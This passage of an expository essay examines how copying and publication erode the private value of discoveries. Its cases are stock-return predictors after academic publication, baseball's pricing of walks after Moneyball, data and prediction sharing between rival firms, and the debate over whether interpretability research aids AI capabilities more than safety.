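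*Contracting for Technological Information* describes the usual worry about invention, that there will be too little of it when inventors gain less from it than the public does.

Whether copying does harm therefore depends on what the lender's signal does. If it only helps the lender win reliable borrowers whom its rivals would have served equally well, the $10 million comes from those rivals and the $5 million spent on research is wasted. Copying would then do some good by discouraging such research. If the signal prevents loans that would have ended in default, it produces a real gain, and copying extends that gain to other lenders' loans. Competition may then lower interest rates, so that much of the gain goes to borrowers rather than to the lender that found the signal or those that copied it.

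### Stock predictors after publication

Academic finance has a good record of what happens when a discovery becomes public, because journal issues are dated. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors of share returns from 80 published studies. Typical predictors were a company's size, its recent share-price gains and the ratio of its accounting value to its market value.

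For most predictors, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They compared the monthly returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between the end of its data and its publication (56 months on average), and the time from publication to 2013.

| Period | Estimated monthly return | Fall from original period |
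| --- | --- | --- |
| Original study's data | 0.582% | |
| After the data end, before publication | 0.432% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.245% | 58% |

The fall in returns before publication is mostly due to luck. Researchers try many predictors, and journals publish the ones that worked, some only by chance. Chance results fade in new data even if nobody has read the study. But some traders see drafts early, and their trades also reduce the return, so luck can explain a fall of at most 26 percent. The remaining fall of 32 percentage points is a minimum estimate of the effect of publication. Traders who read the study buy the favoured shares, which raises their price and leaves less profit for later buyers.

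A predictor might also work because it identifies risky shares, which have to offer higher returns. Publication should not change that, since investors would still want to be paid for the risk. The fall after publication suggests that many of the predictors instead identified mispriced shares.

Returns could also have fallen for a reason unrelated to publication, such as cheaper trading. To check, McLean and Pontiff compared predictors with one another in the same month, which removes any trend that affects them all. The fall after publication was still 53 percent. Trading in the relevant shares also increased, as did bets against the shares predicted to do poorly. Once a predictor was published, its returns moved more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of unpublished ones, as one would expect if the same traders were now using all the published predictors.

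The predictors still earned some return, and they earned more where trading was difficult, such as in small companies and in shares with large price swings unrelated to the wider market. This roughly fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, which implies that traders remove a profit only until it is no longer worth the trouble of pursuing.

Later researchers have disagreed about how much of the decline was due to luck and how widely the result holds. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated in 2020 that selective publication inflated the original returns by only about 12 percent, which would mean that trading caused more of the decline. In the same year, Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller examined 39 national stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors everywhere can read the same journals, so publication seems to lower returns only where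 investors also find it worthwhile to trade on the result.

Traders who read the journals promptly probably gained the most. On average, returns stayed near their pre-publication level for two years after publication, then fell further below it in the third and fourth, although estimates for single years are imprecise. Publishing brings professors jobs and reputation, so the ones who made the discoveries, unlike the lender that paid for its signal, had no need to keep their results secret.

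### Baseball and the price of a walk

In baseball, a discovery lost much of its commercial value even though it remained true. On-base percentage measures how often a batter reaches base, by a hit or a walk. Slugging percentage, an older measure, counts the bases a batter gains from hits and ignores walks. Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball* (2003) described how the Oakland Athletics won games on a small budget by hiring undervalued players who were good at reaching base.

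Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, compared how much each skill helped baseball teams win with how much it raised players' pay. They found that teams had underpaid players for getting on base until 2003, and that this reversed in 2004, the year after *Moneyball* appeared. *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis* calls the speed of this correction surprising and asks whether Hakes and Sauer's method was at fault.

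Baumer and Zimbalist (2014), in *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*, used better contract information and data up to 2012, and found a slower change. A batter whose walk rate was 10 percent higher earned about 1.5 percent more in 1998–2002, 2.4 percent more in 2003–2007 and 2.1 percent more in 2008–2012. Pay for this skill had already begun to rise in 2002, before the book came out. They see the jump in 2004 as a blip in a decades-long trend, and possibly an overreaction.

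The value of walks on the field hardly changed during these years, because a walk puts a batter on first base however many managers know its value. But teams could no longer buy the skill cheaply. They now competed to hire players who drew walks, so most of the money went to those players. The teams could not all gain, because one team's win is another's loss. For the league as a whole, this was close to the situation Hirshleifer described.

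Oakland's advantage may have lasted as long as it did because baseball salaries adjust slowly. Clubs set the pay of players in their first few years, usually near the league minimum, and many older players have long contracts. Baumer and Zimbalist report that teams now guard their analysis to keep their discoveries secret for as long as possible. They add that if other teams overpay for a fashionable skill, a manager who ignores statistics may do better for a while.

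Yashiki and Nakazono (2021), in *Moneyball Revisited*, dispute the claim that the market became more efficient. They first reproduced the original result with data from 1989 to 2018. They then rescaled on-base percentage and slugging percentage by how much each varies, because a one-point difference is more unusual in on-base percentage. On this scale, slugging contributed more to winning both before and after *Moneyball* was published. Slugging also had the larger effect on pay before 2004, but afterwards the two effects were nearly equal. They conclude that teams may have come to undervalue slugging.

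Rescaling can change which skill looks more important, even when both calculations are correct. Suppose a point of on-base percentage is worth twice as much as a point of slugging, but players differ three times as much in slugging. The typical difference in slugging then matters 1.5 times as much as the typical difference in on-base percentage. To judge whether pay is efficient, a team must compare the ratio of the two skills' effects on pay with the ratio of their effects on winning. Rescaling changes both ratios in much the same way, so the reanalysis is better evidence that teams overcorrected than that Oakland had been wrong to buy walks. In all these studies, pay came to reward getting on base more.

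### Rivals that share data and predictions

If copying discourages research, competitors might do better to pool what they know. In federated learning, several firms train one model together without showing each other their raw data. But a firm could free ride by using the shared model while holding back its own data.

*Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models two firms that use data to improve competing products. In the model, once the firms agree to train together, both contribute all their data, because holding some back would make a firm's own product worse by as much as its rival's, and the firm would lose more than it gained. But the firm with more data may refuse to join, because joint training gives away its lead.

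Their formula for a firm's profit shows when this happens. If s measures how close the two products are as substitutes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then

profit = [(2 − s²) × own quality − s × rival's quality]² / [(1 − s²)(4 − s²)²]

Suppose both products start with a quality of 10. The larger firm's data would add 4 to its own product, the smaller firm's data would add 1 to its own, and the combined data would add 4.5 to each.

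| Similarity of products (s) | Larger firm: alone | Larger firm: together | Smaller firm: alone | Smaller firm: together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 23.4 | 43.3 |
| 0.8 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 3.5 | 16.2 |
| 0.9 | 23.6 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

The smaller firm always wants to train together. The larger firm agrees only when the products are different enough that a better rival would take few of its customers. When s is 0.8, the smaller firm gains 12.7 and the larger one loses 9.6, so a payment of 10 would persuade the larger firm and leave both better off. When s is 0.9, the smaller firm's gain no longer covers the larger firm's loss. Meng and colleagues found that such payments change the outcome only at intermediate levels of competition, because the larger firm agrees without them when competition is weak, and the smaller firm gains too little to fund them when competition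 is strong.

The result is more encouraging than the example of the copied signal partly because the firms already have their data. If they had to pay to collect it, each would have a reason to collect less and rely on the other's data, even if both shared everything they had.

Firms can also share predictions instead of training together. Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference*, distinguish between sharing what each firm's model learned from past cases and sharing its predictions about new ones. They find that, depending on the circumstances, the best agreement both firms would accept is to share only what the models learned, only the new predictions, both or neither.

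Two equally accurate lenders can gain a lot from sharing their predictions. Suppose 100 people apply to both lenders, and 50 would repay. A repaid loan earns 10 and a default costs 20. Each lender's model is right about 80 percent of applicants, and the two models make their mistakes independently. Applicants approved by both lenders pick one at random. If both lenders follow only their own models, each earns 60. If they share predictions and lend only when both models approve, they avoid most defaults and each earns 140.

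A lender with a much better model has no such reason to share. A lender whose model was always right would earn at least 300 by keeping its predictions to itself and 250 by sharing them, because sharing would let its rival approve all the same good borrowers. In both papers, the stronger firm doesn't share because it would lose its lead.

Sharing can also hurt people outside the agreement. When the two equal lenders act separately, 48 of the 50 reliable applicants get an offer from at least one of them. That number falls to 32 if the lenders require both models to approve, because 16 of the applicants are approved by only one model.

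In the most unusual agreement that Gafni and colleagues describe, two firms compare their models on past cases but keep new predictions private. This can help both firms if the weaker one learns from the comparison when to leave the market. If two lenders' models approve nearly the same people, the weaker lender may only be splitting the good loans with its rival while taking on extra bad ones, and would do better to stop lending. In a simulation with real loan data, the best choice depended on the conditions. Sometimes it was to share nothing, sometimes to share everything, and sometimes to share only what the models had learned from past cases.

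### Interpretability research and its users

A neural network calculates with a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Its builders can read every number and still not know how the network reaches an answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Many hope to make AI safer, for example by detecting deception inside a model, but some worry that their findings will be more useful to companies building stronger systems than to people working on safety.

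In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that a field that understood neural networks well enough to make them safe would probably discover ways to make them more powerful first. Soares supports the research and thought at the time that it was not close to producing major improvements in AI. Soares wanted researchers to stop publishing once they reached that point, and to share results only within a group of people who had promised not to use them to build stronger systems.

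The main evidence at the time was H3, a language model design from December 2022. Most language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each word to the words before it, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. H3 was an alternative that needed less. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes how the H3 paper drew on research by the AI company Anthropic into "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. A later design called Hyena built on H3, and its paper also credited interpretability research.

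Critics replied that these designs had not improved the leading models. One commenter on the case study knew of other papers that credited interpretability for an advance, but of no such advance that had lasted as models grew. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work on induction heads directly influenced Mamba, another alternative to attention. The critics' reply is weaker now that companies including IBM and Nvidia have released language models that combine Mamba with attention. But crediting the earlier work doesn't show how much longer the designers would have taken without it.

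A more general argument for secrecy in the same discussion is that making models stronger is easier than making them safe, and more people work on it, so any new insight is more likely to be used to make models stronger. But the larger group of readers does not necessarily benefit more. If 1,000 builders and 50 safety researchers read a paper, and 1 in 100 builders and 1 in 5 safety researchers can use it, ten people in each group benefit. Another commenter pointed out that the difficulty of safety research could favour publication, because safety researchers who have no good method might gain a lot from their first, while builders who already have many ways to improve a model gain little from one more.

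Recent evidence suggests that neither group makes much practical use of most findings. In January 2025, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field had produced few tools that anyone used to make leading systems safer in the real world. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that most papers citing interpretability research did not credit it with changing how a model was trained, designed or tested. They also cite a benchmark on which instructing a model, or training it further, often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

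There are exceptions on both sides. Anthropic examined a Claude model's internal activity during a safety audit in 2025. Robotics researchers got record results with a third of the original data by using a method that traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Such cases are hard to put on one side of the dispute, because removing bad training data can make a robot both more capable and less likely to do something dangerous. Orgad and colleagues argue that the field should count both kinds of benefit. One reply to Soares went further, arguing that any effective way to steer a powerful AI system is itself a powerful capability.

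Citation counts also leave out what companies do in private. Most interpretability methods require access to a model's internal numbers, which the owners of the strongest models usually keep secret. An outside safety researcher who publishes a method may therefore be unable to apply it to the systems that worry her most, while the companies that own those systems can use it for safety, performance or both.

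Companies also influence what the public learns. Sharkey and colleagues, several of whom work at AI companies, say that corporate research has advanced the field considerably, but that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. They also report that in 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against regulation by claiming that recent advances had solved the problem of not knowing how AI models reach their conclusions. The claim was false, but it shows that a firm can benefit from the reputation of interpretability research without using any of its methods.

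Academic researchers, like the finance professors, get much of their reward from publishing. Orgad and colleagues complain that journals and conferences accept papers for new methods without considering whether the methods are useful, and that reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. A researcher can therefore gain from a finding that nobody uses, whereas the lender that paid for its signal earned money from it only if it worked.

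Secrecy would also have drawbacks. In a reply to Soares, one commenter compared interpretability to software libraries, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small faults. The commenter would accept AI progress arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. A closed network would lose most of the users who help improve such tools, although it might still suit a single finding that clearly helped builders more than anyone else.

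Researchers may not know before they publish a finding that it will help people design new models. Researchers studied induction heads to explain how existing models learn from the text they are given, and people later used that work to design new ones.
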